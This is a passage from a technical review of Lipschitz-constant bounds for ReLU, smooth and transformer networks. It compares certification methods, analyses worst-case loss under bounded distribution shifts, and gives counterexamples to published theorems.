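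Xu and Sivaranjani compared the methods on 40 random networks with 2 to 100 layers and 20 to 100 units per layer, with a limit of 15 minutes per network. With 80 units per layer, LipSDP-Neuron failed at 30 layers and LipSDP-Layer at 50. The running time of the two ECLipsE methods grew linearly with depth, and their bounds stayed very close to those of the corresponding LipSDP variants. The advantage over the layer product increased with depth, as expected if every composition adds slack.

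In these tests, CPLip, an earlier algorithm by Combettes and Pesquet, gave tighter bounds than LipSDP and the most accurate overall on small networks, but it returned no bound within the time limit on networks with more than 20 layers. LipDiff, which recasts LipSDP as an eigenvalue problem, gave bounds 10 to 100 times the layer product on moderately sized networks and 10⁴ to 10⁶ times the layer product on networks with 50 layers. These LipDiff bounds are useless, because a user can always take the layer product instead.

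Width remains an obstacle. On networks with 50 layers, ECLipsE exceeded a 30-minute limit once the width reached 300, while ECLipsE-Fast took 15.63 seconds at a width of 1,000. On four three-layer networks trained to at least 97 per cent accuracy on the MNIST handwritten digits, all the methods gave very similar bounds, so the fastest was the best choice. None of these experiments includes the exact constant, so they show how far the methods improve on the layer product but not how much slack remains.

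Later work has mainly pursued faster computation and the use of local information. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) gives each unit its own range of possible slopes over a chosen input region. For example, a unit that stays inactive throughout the region is assigned a slope of 0 instead of the full range from 0 to 1. This recovers the bias information that LipSDP discards, and the bounds approach the exact Jacobian norm on small enough regions. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) describes EP-LipSDP, another eigenvalue formulation, which keeps the optimal LipSDP bound. This removes a computational obstacle, but the bound is still as loose as LipSDP's.

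### The exact constant of a ReLU network

A ReLU network divides the input space into activation cells, regions in which the same units are active. Within a cell the network is affine, so its Jacobian is constant. The smallest Lipschitz constant of the logits is the largest Jacobian norm over all the cells that exist. A straight path between two inputs crosses finitely many cells, and in each the logits change by at most this largest norm times the distance travelled. A short move within the cell with the largest norm, in the direction that changes the logits most, attains this bound.

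Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, prove the corresponding result for every Lipschitz function and any choice of norms. They also address the problem that a search over gradients computed by software could return the wrong constant. For example, the function 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere. But PyTorch, a common neural network library, sets the slope of ReLU at 0 to 0, so it computes a slope of 2 at x = 0. Jordan and Dimakis show that this problem does not arise for networks in general position, which means roughly that the boundaries where units switch on and off do not overlap in degenerate ways. Almost every choice of weights satisfies this condition.

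The exact constant is hard to compute because a network can have so many cells. A network with 60 ReLU units has up to 2⁶⁰ activation patterns, about 10¹⁸, and it is not obvious which ones occur. Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that computing the exact constant is NP-hard under the ℓ2 norm, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently for all networks. For the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms, Jordan and Dimakis showed that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a fixed factor of the true constant, under a standard assumption about the difficulty of logic problems. The best factor such an algorithm could guarantee grows almost in proportion to the size of the network.

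These are results about the worst possible networks, and an exact search may still finish quickly on a particular one. Jordan and Dimakis built such a search, LipMIP, on mixed-integer programming, which optimises a linear function when some variables must be whole numbers. It works as follows:

1. Choose a bounded input region and compute lower and upper limits on the input to each ReLU unit over that region.
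2. Give each unit a variable that equals 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is not.
3. Write the network's output and its gradient as linear constraints on these variables.
4. Maximise the dual norm of the gradient.

If the solver stops early, its current upper bound is still a valid Lipschitz constant. Allowing the 0–1 variables to take fractional values gives a bound, called LipLP, that is faster to compute. LipMIP takes exponential time in the worst case, and its inventors do not expect it to scale to large image classifiers.

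Other methods check whether an easier-to-compute bound is exact. Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, strengthen the semidefinite program with constraints specific to ReLU and use its dual to test whether the resulting bound equals the true constant. Their program is too large to solve for networks with hundreds of ReLU units, so they first construct a smaller network that behaves identically near the chosen input. *MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem* (2024) computes lower and upper bounds from related optimisation problems and gives conditions under which they are equal. If either method shows that its bound is exact, the constant is known without a search over every cell.

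### How large the gaps are

Since LipMIP gives the true constant, Jordan and Dimakis could measure how far other methods miss it. One set of networks had 60 hidden units and learned to distinguish the digits 1 and 7 in MNIST; there the region was a small ℓ∞ ball of size 0.1. The other had 70 hidden units and 10 inputs and learned from synthetic data, with the whole unit cube as the region. The table divides each estimate by the exact constant and adds the average running time in seconds:

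| Method | MNIST, ratio | Time | Synthetic, ratio | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gradient at random test points | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| LipMIP (exact) | 1 | 69 | 1 | 39 |
| LipLP | 1.39 | 0.23 | 4.62 | 0.03 |
| FastLip | 1.63 | 0.002 | 4.88 | 0.001 |
| LipSDP | 2.14 | 21 | 1.39 | 2.7 |
| Product of layer norms | 3.13 | under 0.001 | 10.97 | under 0.001 |

FastLip is an earlier method that combines limits on each unit's activity across the layers. FastLip and LipLP give tighter bounds than LipSDP on the small MNIST regions but much looser bounds on the full cube. This is probably because many units stay on or stay off throughout a small region, and only the local methods can use that fact. Over the full cube, more units can switch, and LipSDP handles their interaction better.

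Part of the slack in the last two rows comes from a change of norm. The exact values are for the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ norm, but spectral norms are for ℓ2, so Jordan and Dimakis multiply the layer product by √d, where d is the number of input coordinates. For inputs measured in the ℓ∞ norm, this conversion is exact only if every coordinate of the gradient has the same magnitude. CIFAR-10 has 3,072 coordinates, which makes √d about 55, so even a tight ℓ2 constant can give a loose bound for the ℓ∞ budgets common in image experiments. LipSDP also produces an ℓ2 constant and needs the same conversion, so √d cancels in the ratio between the last two rows. The layer product is 1.5 times the LipSDP bound on MNIST and 7.9 times on the synthetic data.

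Sampling gradients, by contrast, underestimates the Lipschitz constant. The steepest gradient at random test points reached only 58 and 67 per cent of the true constant, so a bound based on it would not be valid.

The smaller MNIST ratios from local methods do not carry over to order-1 certificates. A constant computed for a ball of radius 0.1 around an image limits the loss only inside that ball. This is enough for order-infinity budgets up to 0.1, but an order-1 adversary can move some mass anywhere in the pixel box.

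Jordan and Dimakis also followed networks through training and found that the true constant and the absolute errors of the estimates rose together. Penalising the squared size of the weights, a routine way to limit overfitting, led to a larger true constant than using no penalty. Training on adversarial examples gave the smallest constant among the methods they tried. A training method can thus shrink the weights, and with them many of the easily computed bounds, without reducing the true constant.

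### From the logits to the loss

The factor 2^(1/r), which turns a Lipschitz constant for the logits into one for the loss, comes from the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits. This gradient is p minus the one-hot label for y, where p is the vector of softmax probabilities and y is the true class. Its entry for the true class is −(1 − p_y), and its other entries are the probabilities of the other classes, which add up to 1 − p_y.

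For a given sum, the r-norm of the rivals' entries is largest when one rival has all the probability. Therefore

‖p − one-hot label‖_r ≤ [(1 − p_y)^r + (1 − p_y)^r]^(1/r) = 2^(1/r) × (1 − p_y) ≤ 2^(1/r).

Let s be the exponent of the dual norm, so that 1/r + 1/s = 1. By Hölder's inequality, the change in loss is at most this r-norm times the s-norm of the change in the logits. If J is the Jacobian, and its norm compares the s-norm of the change in the logits with the r-norm of the change in the input, then

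L = 2^(1/r) × max‖J‖

is a Lipschitz constant of the cross-entropy. The factor is 2 for r = 1, √2 for r = 2 and 1 for r = ∞. The margin loss has the same constant, since each margin changes by at most 2^(1/r) times the s-norm of the change in the logits.

Le and colleagues print the exponent as 1/s in the theorem that states this formula, but their proof derives 1/r. The two agree only for r = 2. For r below 2, the factor 2^(1/s) is too small and the bound can fail. For example, suppose the input is a single number x, the two logits are x and −x, and r = 1. The largest entry of the Jacobian has size 1, so the formula with 1/s gives L = 1. If the second class is the true one, the cross-entropy is ln(1 + e^(2x)), whose slope exceeds L for positive x and approaches 2 as x grows. For r above 2, the printed factor is valid but larger than necessary, and at r = ∞ it doubles the bound.

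Cranko and colleagues leave the factor out. They state that the cross-entropy of a linear softmax classifier has a Lipschitz constant no larger than the operator norm of its weight matrix. This is correct if the norm on the logits is ℓ1, but not for the spectral norm, which they discuss as a special case. The logits x and −x are again a counterexample. Their weight matrix has spectral norm √2, but the loss has slopes approaching 2.

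### The pairwise margin constant

The Jacobian-norm formula bounds the change in the whole logit vector, but the loss depends only on the differences between logits. Adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves both losses unchanged but can make the Jacobian norm arbitrarily large. The pairwise margin constant avoids this because it is the largest Lipschitz constant of any logit difference θ_j − θ_k.

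It is a valid constant for both losses. The margin loss is the maximum of several such differences, and a maximum never changes faster than the fastest of its terms. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the input is

Σ p_k × gradient of (θ_k − θ_y), summed over the rivals k.

This is a weighted sum of the margins' gradients, with weights that add up to at most 1, so its dual norm cannot exceed the largest dual norm among those gradients.

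It is also at most 2^(1/r) × max‖J‖. The difference between two logits is the dot product of the logit vector with a vector that has one entry of 1, one of −1 and zeros elsewhere. The r-norm of that second vector is 2^(1/r), so by Hölder's inequality the difference changes by at most 2^(1/r) times the s-norm of the change in the logit vector.

Two linear logits with gradients a and b under the ℓ2 norm show how much the two constants can differ. The pairwise margin constant is ‖a − b‖, which is also the smallest constant of the loss:

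| Gradients | √2 × Jacobian norm | Pairwise margin constant |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | 1.41‖b‖ | ‖b‖ |
| a = b | 2‖a‖ | 0 |
| a and b perpendicular, equal lengths | 1.41‖a‖ | 1.41‖a‖ |
| a = −b | 2‖a‖ | 2‖a‖ |

When a = 0, the formula with the Jacobian is too large by a factor of √2. When a = b, the loss never changes, but the formula gives 2‖a‖. The two constants agree in the last two rows because one of the input directions that changes the logits most raises one logit and lowers the other by the same amount.

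With more classes the gap can be much wider. Suppose half of K logits have gradient a and the other half −a. The pairwise margin constant under the ℓ2 norm is 2‖a‖, while √2 times the Jacobian norm is √(2K) × ‖a‖. The second is larger by a factor of 2.2 for the 10 classes of CIFAR-10 and 22 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large photo dataset. With inputs in the ℓ∞ norm the factor is K/2, which gives 5 and 500. Real networks need not have such regular gradients, but the formula allows them.

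The improvement requires no new algorithm, because LipMIP, LipSDP and the layer product all apply directly to the difference between two logits. That difference is itself the output of a ReLU network, whose last layer is the difference between two rows of the original network's last weight matrix. With the layer product, one only has to replace the norm of the last matrix with the largest distance between any two of its rows. LipMIP needs one run per pair of classes, which means 45 runs for 10 classes and 499,500 for 1,000.

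With three or more classes, the pairwise margin constant can be larger than the smallest Lipschitz constant of the loss, because the steepest margin may involve a rival class that has little or no effect on the loss. For example, let the true class and one rival both have the constant logit 0, and let another rival have the logit −20 + 10·ReLU(x) − 10·ReLU(x − 1). That logit rises from −20 to −10 with slope 10, so the pairwise margin constant is 10. But the margin loss is 0 everywhere, and the slope of the cross-entropy never exceeds 0.0003.

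### Networks built to have a known constant

Another approach is to design the network so that its constant is known in advance. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2022) studies 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output never changes by more than the input does in the ℓ2 norm. Its experiments use orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of a vector, and the GroupSort2 activation function, which sorts the values within each pair of units. The iterative Björck algorithm keeps the matrices orthogonal during training.

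The activation function affects how tight the bound is. A ReLU network with orthogonal weights is 1-Lipschitz, but every inactive unit removes part of the gradient, so the true slope can be far below 1. GroupSort2 only reorders its inputs, so its Jacobian is a permutation matrix, which preserves the gradient's length. In a GroupSort2 network with orthogonal weights, each logit therefore has a gradient of length exactly 1 at almost every input if no layer is wider than the one before it. A layer that is wider than the one before it can shorten the gradient during backpropagation.

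In such a network with orthonormal rows in the last matrix, the four constants coincide. The layer product and the largest Jacobian norm are both 1, so the LipSDP bound between them is also 1. The difference between any two logits has a gradient of length √2 everywhere, which is √2 times the Jacobian norm. The network's constant then has no slack, but the bound on the worst-case loss can still be loose because the steepest direction can change from one cell to the next.

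Every network with a finite Lipschitz constant makes the same decisions as some 1-Lipschitz function, because dividing all the logits by a large enough number lowers the constant to 1 without changing which logit is largest. For two classes, Béthune and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on the classifier, some 1-Lipschitz function makes the same decisions and has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere. To demonstrate the expressive power of 1-Lipschitz networks, they trained one to 99.96 per cent training accuracy on CIFAR-100 with random labels.

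A known Lipschitz constant also provides a certificate for each input. If f is 1-Lipschitz and its sign gives the class, no change shorter than |f(x)| can alter the decision at x. For example, a linear classifier with margin 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2 has Lipschitz constant 5, and dividing the margin by 5 gives a 1-Lipschitz function whose value at (0, 0) is −0.4. The certified distance is 0.4, which is exactly the distance to the decision boundary. If the constant were overestimated by a factor of two, the certified distance would be only 0.2.

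The true accuracy under attack is at least the accuracy measured with these certificates and at most the accuracy measured with an actual attack. Béthune and colleagues show that these two limits can be equal in an ideal case, where |f(x)| is the distance from x to the boundary of the best possible classifier. A single step of that length down the slope of |f| then reaches the boundary, so the certificate is exact and the simplest gradient attack finds the closest adversarial example. Nobody can construct this function directly, because the best possible classifier is unknown. A trained network with a gradient of length 1 may still have certificates that are too small, since the path of steepest change can bend before it reaches the boundary.

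Fixing the network's constant leaves the scale of the loss open. Béthune and colleagues multiply the output by a temperature τ before computing the cross-entropy, which gives the loss a Lipschitz constant of τ. Suppose every example lies on the correct side with |f(x)| = 0.5. The Lipschitz bound V(0) + τε then depends on the temperature as follows:

| Temperature τ | V(0) | Bound at ε = 0.03 | Bound at ε = 0.1 |
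|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.474 | 0.504 | 0.574 |
| 10 | 0.007 | 0.307 | 1.007 |

The higher temperature gives the better bound for the small budget and the worse one for the large budget. In Béthune and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, changing the temperature raised either accuracy on unaltered images or robustness and lowered the other. With a suitable temperature, a small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2 per cent validation accuracy.

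Without a constraint, training increases the scale indefinitely. To bring the cross-entropy close to zero on two examples with different labels, a network must keep moving their logits further apart, while the distance between the examples stays fixed. Béthune and colleagues prove that the network's Lipschitz constant then tends to infinity. As V(0) falls towards zero during such training, the slope of the Lipschitz bound grows without limit.

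## Do the results carry over to smooth networks and transformers?

The upper bound V(0) + Lε carries over to smooth networks because it requires only a finite Lipschitz constant. Le and colleagues also give a lower bound on V(ε) for ReLU networks, which does not carry over. It uses rays that stay inside one activation cell of a ReLU network, so a slope found at one point of such a ray holds along the rest of it. Smooth activation functions have no such cells, and neither does the self-attention in transformers.

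### The theorem for smooth networks

Le and colleagues state their Theorem 3.3 for any differentiable network and have activations such as GELU and SiLU in mind. GELU multiplies its input x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and SiLU multiplies x by 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Like ReLU, both approach 0 far to the left and x far to the right. According to the theorem, for every positive budget,

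V(0) + lε ≤ V(ε) ≤ V(0) + Lε.

Here L is the largest Jacobian norm times the factor for the loss, and l is the steepest slope of the difference between any two logits, over all inputs and all unit directions. The upper bound follows from the chain rule and holds with the factor 2^(1/r).

The lower bound V(0) + lε looks doubtful because it would also be an upper bound, since l, the pairwise margin constant, is a valid Lipschitz constant for both losses. It would therefore be exact for every differentiable network, every sample and every budget. A network with bounded logits contradicts this. Suppose the true class has the logit 0, the rival has the logit tanh(x), and the sample is one example at x = 0, where the slope is steepest. The margin loss can never exceed 1, but the supposed lower bound is ε, which grows without limit.

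The error is in the proof, which refers back to the ReLU case. It takes the point x* and the direction u* with the steepest slope and moves a little mass to x* + αu*. The distance α must be large so that moving from the sample to x* hardly affects the average rate. Le and colleagues' theorem for ReLU networks considers only directions that never leave the cell, so the slope stays constant over that distance. Theorem 3.3 has no such restriction, and the slope of a smooth network at x* does not determine how the loss behaves far away.

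### A counterexample with unbounded logits

The lower bound can also fail at every budget when the logits are unbounded. The following example does not come from the literature, but it is easy to check by hand. Let the true class have the logit 0 and the rival the logit

m(x) = x/2 + tanh(x)/2,

with one example at x = 2. The slope of m is 1 at x = 0 and falls towards 1/2 on either side, so l = 1. At the example, the slope is already down to 0.535. Moving right, the adversary meets slopes between 0.535 and 0.5, and moving left lowers the loss. No move therefore gains more than 0.535 per unit of distance under the margin loss.

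To the right of the example, m is concave, so the best plan is to move all the mass by ε. Under cross-entropy, the slope at the example is only 0.436, but it rises towards 0.5, and the adversary does best by moving a little mass very far. The exact rises are:

| Budget ε | Lower bound in Theorem 3.3 | Exact rise, margin loss | Exact rise, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.05 |
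| 1 | 1 | 0.516 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.018 | 5 |

For cross-entropy, the supposed lower bound is higher than the best Lipschitz upper bound, because the smallest Lipschitz constant of that loss is about 0.553.

The example is a smooth analogue of Le and colleagues' one-dimensional loss with the sample at x = 2. In both, the steep part lies behind the sample.

GELU is a counterexample. Its slope peaks at 1.129 at x = √2 and then falls back towards 1. If the rival's logit is GELU(x) and the example is at x = 5, the theorem would give a rise of at least 1.129ε, but the actual rise is at most 1.00001ε. SiLU's slope also rises above 1, peaking at about 1.10.

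### What survives

The asymptotic slope is still a valid lower bound on the growth of V, since the proof doesn't rely on ReLU. Le and colleagues' discussion of their theorem suggests the same, because it describes bounds driven by how the Jacobian behaves far along a ray. Theorem 3.3 becomes correct if l is defined as the growth rate at infinity of a margin for a label in the sample, instead of the steepest slope anywhere.

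For a GELU or SiLU network, this rate is the same as for the ReLU network with the same weights and biases. GELU never differs from ReLU by more than 0.17, and SiLU never by more than 0.28. When ReLU replaces these activations, each layer adds a bounded error and multiplies the earlier errors by at most a constant. The logits of the two networks therefore differ by at most a fixed amount over the whole input space, which does not change the growth rate at infinity. Any valid lower bound on the asymptotic slope of the ReLU network also holds for the smooth one.

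A Lipschitz bound that is exact for ReLU can be loose for GELU. When the rival's logit is a single unit, the bound for the margin loss is exact at every budget for ReLU, whose asymptotic slope and Lipschitz constant L are both 1. GELU also has an asymptotic slope of 1, but its L is 1.129, so the bound is about 13 per cent too steep at large budgets. The product of layer norms is affected more, because each GELU layer can multiply it by up to 1.129, and twelve layers by up to 4.3.

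*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026), by a co-author of Theorem 3.3, gives a lower bound that requires no assumption about how the loss behaves at infinity. For each example, let g(t) be the largest rise in loss within distance t. An order-1 adversary can choose any t ≥ ε, move a fraction ε/t of the example's mass up to that distance and gain ε × g(t)/t. Averaging the best such gain for each example over the sample gives a lower bound on the rise in V. The bound holds for any loss, smooth or not, and also on bounded inputs. In the counterexample, it gives the exact rise for both losses, with t = ε for the margin loss and t going to infinity for cross-entropy.

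Gradients at the sample points also remain useful, but only for very small budgets. The root mean square of their dual norms, which gives the initial slope of V at order 2, is one case of an estimate that Chu describes for every order p. In it, V initially rises at the rate

(average of the gradients' dual norms to the power q)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Chu notes that this estimate holds only as ε approaches 0 and is not an upper bound. At order 1, q is infinite and the rate becomes the largest gradient norm at any example. That rate can be too small even for tiny budgets, because a little mass can move very far at order 1. In the counterexample, the initial slope for cross-entropy is 0.436 at order 2 but 0.5 at order 1.

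### Why self-attention has no global constant

A transformer works on a sequence of vectors called tokens, which represent pieces of text or patches of an image. Self-attention multiplies all the tokens by a fixed matrix, then replaces each token with a weighted average of the results. To get the weights for token i, the layer multiplies the tokens by other matrices, takes the dot product of token i with every token, and applies softmax. The tokens therefore determine both the values in the average and their weights.

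Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that this operation has no finite Lipschitz constant on an unbounded input space, whichever ℓp norm is used. Their argument is simplest when each token is a single number. The weight of token j in the average for token i is then proportional to e^(a·xᵢ·xⱼ), where a is a fixed non-zero number. If xᵢ = 0, all n weights are equal. A small change in xᵢ shifts weight towards the tokens on one side, and this matters more when the tokens are far apart. The slope of output i with respect to xᵢ is

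a × variance of the tokens + 1/n.

With a = 1 and the tokens 0, c and −c, the slope at the first token is (2c² + 1)/3. It is 1 for c = 1, 67 for c = 10 and 6,667 for c = 100. Since c can be arbitrarily large, no finite Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs. Kim and colleagues show that adding bias terms to the dot products does not help, and they warn that training may become unstable when some tokens are near zero and others are large.

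The steep region can be very narrow. For c = 100, moving the first token from 0 to 0.1 puts nearly all the weight on the token at 100, and the slope drops from 6,667 to less than 0.5.

The worst-case loss can be finite even when the Lipschitz constant is infinite. Self-attention outputs weighted averages, and a weighted average is never longer than its longest term, so the output grows at most in proportion to the input. For example, let the margin be the first output of the one-dimensional layer, measure distance in the ℓ∞ norm, and let the sample be a single sequence of zeros. Moving the sequence a distance D raises the margin to at most D, and moving every token to D attains this maximum. The worst-case margin loss is therefore V(0) + ε at every budget ε, while the Lipschitz bound is infinite.

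### Normalisation and bounded inputs

*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) concludes from the theorem of Kim and colleagues that transformers are not globally Lipschitz either, and that all existing upper bounds need bounded inputs. This is correct for transformers without normalisation layers, but most transformers have these layers, which rescale each token to a roughly fixed length. Castin, Ablin and Peyré point out in *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) that the tokens reaching self-attention therefore lie in a ball whose radius R depends only on the network's parameters.

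In the now more common design, normalisation comes directly before self-attention. If the normalisation layer also has a finite Lipschitz constant, the two layers together have one on the whole input space. The usual formula makes the normalisation layer's constant finite by adding a small positive number c to the variance before dividing by the square root, but the constant is large. Chu gives 1/√c for a layer that divides by the root mean square, which is 316 for c = 0.00001.

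That constant greatly overstates the effect of long moves. For a token with 768 coordinates and the same c, Chu's bound on the change in the layer's output is 27 for a move of length 0.1, compared with 32 from the Lipschitz constant. For a move of length 1, the bounds are 55 and 316. Chu's bound levels off because the output cannot change by more than the diameter of the ball that contains it. Chu finds that attention weights level off in the same way on bounded inputs. After scaling to equal Lipschitz constants, normalisation behaves much like tanh, and attention much like the sigmoid function.

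### Growth with sequence length

Castin and colleagues prove that if all tokens lie in a ball of radius R, the Lipschitz constant of self-attention on sequences of n tokens is at most C√n, where C depends on R and the layer's weights. They measure distance with the ℓ2 norm over all coordinates of all tokens. They also show that this growth rate is the best possible for sequences that are not too long.

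The √n factor arises, for example, when all n tokens put almost their full weight on the same token. Moving that token by a small δ then moves every output by about δ, so the combined output moves by about √n × δ in the ℓ2 norm. But on bounded inputs the dot products are also bounded, so a single token cannot keep almost all the weight as n grows. For very long sequences, a different bound applies, which does not depend on n but grows faster than exponentially with R. Castin and colleagues show that this second bound cannot be improved much either.

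They also measured the local constant, the norm of the Jacobian at a given input, for attention layers in the language models BERT and GPT-2. With sequence length n, it grew roughly like n^(1/4) on extracts of ordinary text and like √n on inputs constructed to be as sensitive as possible. Making a sequence 16 times longer would double the constant for ordinary text and quadruple it for the constructed inputs. The √n bound therefore has the right growth rate for the worst inputs, but it becomes looser for ordinary text as sequences get longer. These measurements cover single attention layers, so they don't give a constant for a whole transformer or its loss. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, the 2026 review, still presents the √n bound on a ball as the tighter of the results it compares.

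Changing the attention mechanism can give a finite Lipschitz constant without limiting the inputs. Kim and colleagues replace the dot product between two transformed tokens with their negative squared distance, and use the same matrix to transform both. For n tokens, their bound for this "L2 self-attention" grows like log n in the ℓ∞ norm and √n × log n in the ℓ2 norm. With 1,024 tokens and 64 coordinates per attention head, the factor that multiplies the weight norms is about 18 in the ℓ∞ bound and 75 in the ℓ2 bound.

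### What depth does to the bound

Le and colleagues extend their upper bound to transformers in Corollary 3.4, using the attention constants of Kim and colleagues and of Castin and colleagues. They multiply the constants of successive layers. Most layers in a transformer are residual, which means that they add their result f(x) to their input x, and such a layer has a constant of at most 1 plus the constant of f. A transformer block usually has two residual layers, one with self-attention and one with a small feedforward network. If every f has the same constant, the product over the blocks is:

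| Constant of each f | 12 blocks | 24 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.8 | 97 |
| 0.5 | 17,000 | 280 million |
| 1 | 17 million | 280 trillion |

The product of the layer bounds also grows with sequence length n. If each attention layer's bound scales as √n, making the sequence four times longer doubles that bound, which can raise the product for 12 blocks by a factor of up to 2¹², or 4,096.

For the product to be exact, the layers must align, as in any such product, and each f must also stretch its input in the same direction as the residual connection. For example, if f(x) = −x/2, the layer computes x/2 and has a Lipschitz constant of 0.5, but the rule gives 1.5. If all 24 residual layers in 12 blocks had this threefold error, the bound would be too large by a factor of about 280 billion.

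Many transformers also normalise the tokens just before computing the logits, which bounds every margin. Suppose the final token has 768 coordinates and a length of at most √768, about 27.7, and the weight vectors of any two classes are at most 1 apart. Then no shift can raise the average margin loss by more than 55.4, whatever the budget. With L = 17 million, the Lipschitz bound exceeds 55.4 once the budget is above about 0.0000033. Because the logits are bounded, the asymptotic slope is zero, so even the smallest Lipschitz constant cannot make the bound exact at every budget unless the loss is constant.

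## How close do lower bounds from sample points come to the exact value?

Suppose a classifier has an average loss of 0.1, and its Lipschitz bound puts the worst-case loss at no more than 5. The network may be fragile, or the bound may be loose, and a lower bound can help tell which. If someone finds a distribution within the budget whose average loss is 4.8, the network is fragile and the bound is nearly exact. If the highest average loss anyone finds is 0.2, either explanation is still possible, because a better search might find a higher loss.

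Any distribution within the budget gives a lower bound on V(ε). The methods below differ in which distributions they consider.

### Rays in unbounded cells

A ReLU network is affine inside an activation cell, so every margin changes at a constant rate along a straight line there. If the cell is unbounded, an adversary starting in it can move forever in some directions without leaving. These directions form the cell's recession cone. A direction belongs to the cone if moving along it inside the cell never lowers the input of an active unit or raises the input of an inactive one.

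In Theorem 3.1, Le and colleagues use these directions to build a lower bound. Let l be the largest slope of any margin over all unit directions in the activation cells' recession cones. Then V(0) + lε ≤ V(ε). The adversary moves a small share of one example's mass so far along the best ray that the detour needed to reach the ray becomes negligible.

The printed formula for l allows any class as the true class, but the proof needs the sample to contain an example with that label. Suppose class A has the logit 0, class B has the logit ReLU(x), and the sample is one example at x = 0 with the label B. Its margin is −ReLU(x), which never exceeds its value of 0 at x = 0, so V(ε) = V(0). The printed formula still gives l = 1, because it also allows A as the true class, and B's logit can rise above A's. The theorem holds if the true class is limited to labels in the sample, and l has that meaning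 from here on.

With this correction, l equals the asymptotic slope whenever that slope is positive, because a ReLU network has finitely many cells and a loss that keeps growing with distance must grow along the rays of some unbounded cell. By the earlier result on the asymptotic slope, the Lipschitz bound on an unbounded input space is then exact at every budget if and only if l equals the smallest Lipschitz constant. If l is smaller, V(ε) exceeds V(0) + lε by at most a constant that doesn't depend on ε. At small budgets, this excess can account for the entire increase in worst-case loss. For the network with the rival logit ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x − 2), the loss levels off in both directions, so l = 0, but the worst-case loss rises by ε/2 for budgets up to 2.

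### Why the dual-norm maximisers matter

Theorem 3.1 also shows that l = L, where L is the largest Jacobian norm times 2^(1/r), if two conditions hold. First, in the cell with the largest Jacobian norm, the dual-norm maximiser of the steepest margin lies in the recession cone. Second, the factor 2^(1/r) adds no slack, which requires the difference between the two logits to change as fast as the Jacobian norm allows.

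The choice of norm can decide whether a maximiser stays in the cell. Let the true class have the logit 0 and the rival the logit min(x₁, x₂), which a ReLU network can compute, and put the sample at (0, 0). The gradient is (1, 0) where x₁ < x₂ and (0, 1) where x₁ > x₂. Its dual norm is 1 under all three norms, so L = 1 for the margin loss. The slope l of the lower bound is different for each:

| Input norm | Smallest L | l | Best direction of length 1 |
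|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 1 | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| ℓ2 | 1 | 0.71 | (0.71, 0.71) |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) |

Under ℓ∞, V(ε) = V(0) + lε at every budget, so the Lipschitz bound is exact. It is loose under the other two norms. Under ℓ2, the only unit direction that maximises the inner product with the gradient (1, 0) is (1, 0) itself, and moving in that direction leads out of the region x₁ < x₂. Under ℓ∞, every direction (1, t) with t between −1 and 1 is a maximiser, and moving along (1, 1) never leaves the region.

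Checking a single maximiser can therefore fail to show that a bound is exact. Le and colleagues' formula for the ℓ∞ norm takes the sign of each gradient entry, which gives (1, 0) and (0, 1) in this example. Each direction leads out of its region, so the condition appears to fail even though l = L.

### A shortcut through the bias-free network

Computing l from its definition means listing every cell, which Le and colleagues call impractical. There is a way round the listing that they do not use. Set all the network's biases to zero. Because ReLU(cx) = c·ReLU(x) for every positive c, doubling the input of the new network doubles its logits. Its logits also differ from the original ones by at most a fixed amount over the whole input space, so both networks grow at the same rate at infinity. Therefore

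l = the largest margin of the bias-free network over all inputs of length 1 and all labels in the sample.

The margin of the bias-free network on any direction of length 1 is a valid lower bound. Finding the best direction can be hard, but a poor search still gives a valid, though weaker, bound.

### The sample-cell bound

Le and colleagues instead propose a practical version in Corollary 3.2, the sample-cell lower bound l_N. They search only the cells that contain sample points and use the sample point's label as the true class. Because this search covers fewer cells and labels, l_N ≤ l.

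The restriction can exclude the directions that determine the exact value. Suppose the margin is ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1), which has slope 0 for x < 0, slope 1 between 0 and 1, and slope 2 beyond that, and the sample is one example at x = 0.5. The cell containing the example runs from 0 to 1, and moving far enough in either direction leaves it, so l_N has nothing to maximise over. But the asymptotic slope and the smallest Lipschitz constant are both 2, so the bound V(0) + 2ε is exact at every budget.

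The adversary approaches it by moving less mass farther. Under the margin loss, a move of D ≥ 0.5 to the right raises the loss by 2D − 0.5, or 2 − 0.5/D per unit of distance. With a budget of 0.1 the results are:

| Distance D | Share of mass moved | Gain per unit of distance | Rise in average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 10% | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.95 | 0.195 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 1.995 | 0.1995 |

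The best pointwise move, in the first row, reaches only half the exact rise of 0.2. The bias-free network gives the exact slope immediately. Its margin is 2·ReLU(x), which is 2 in the direction x = 1.

l_N depends on where the example lies. At x = 2, the cell is unbounded to the right and l_N = 2. At x = −1, the cell is unbounded only to the left, where the margin is flat, so l_N = 0. For large budgets, the worst-case loss grows at a rate of 2 wherever the example lies.

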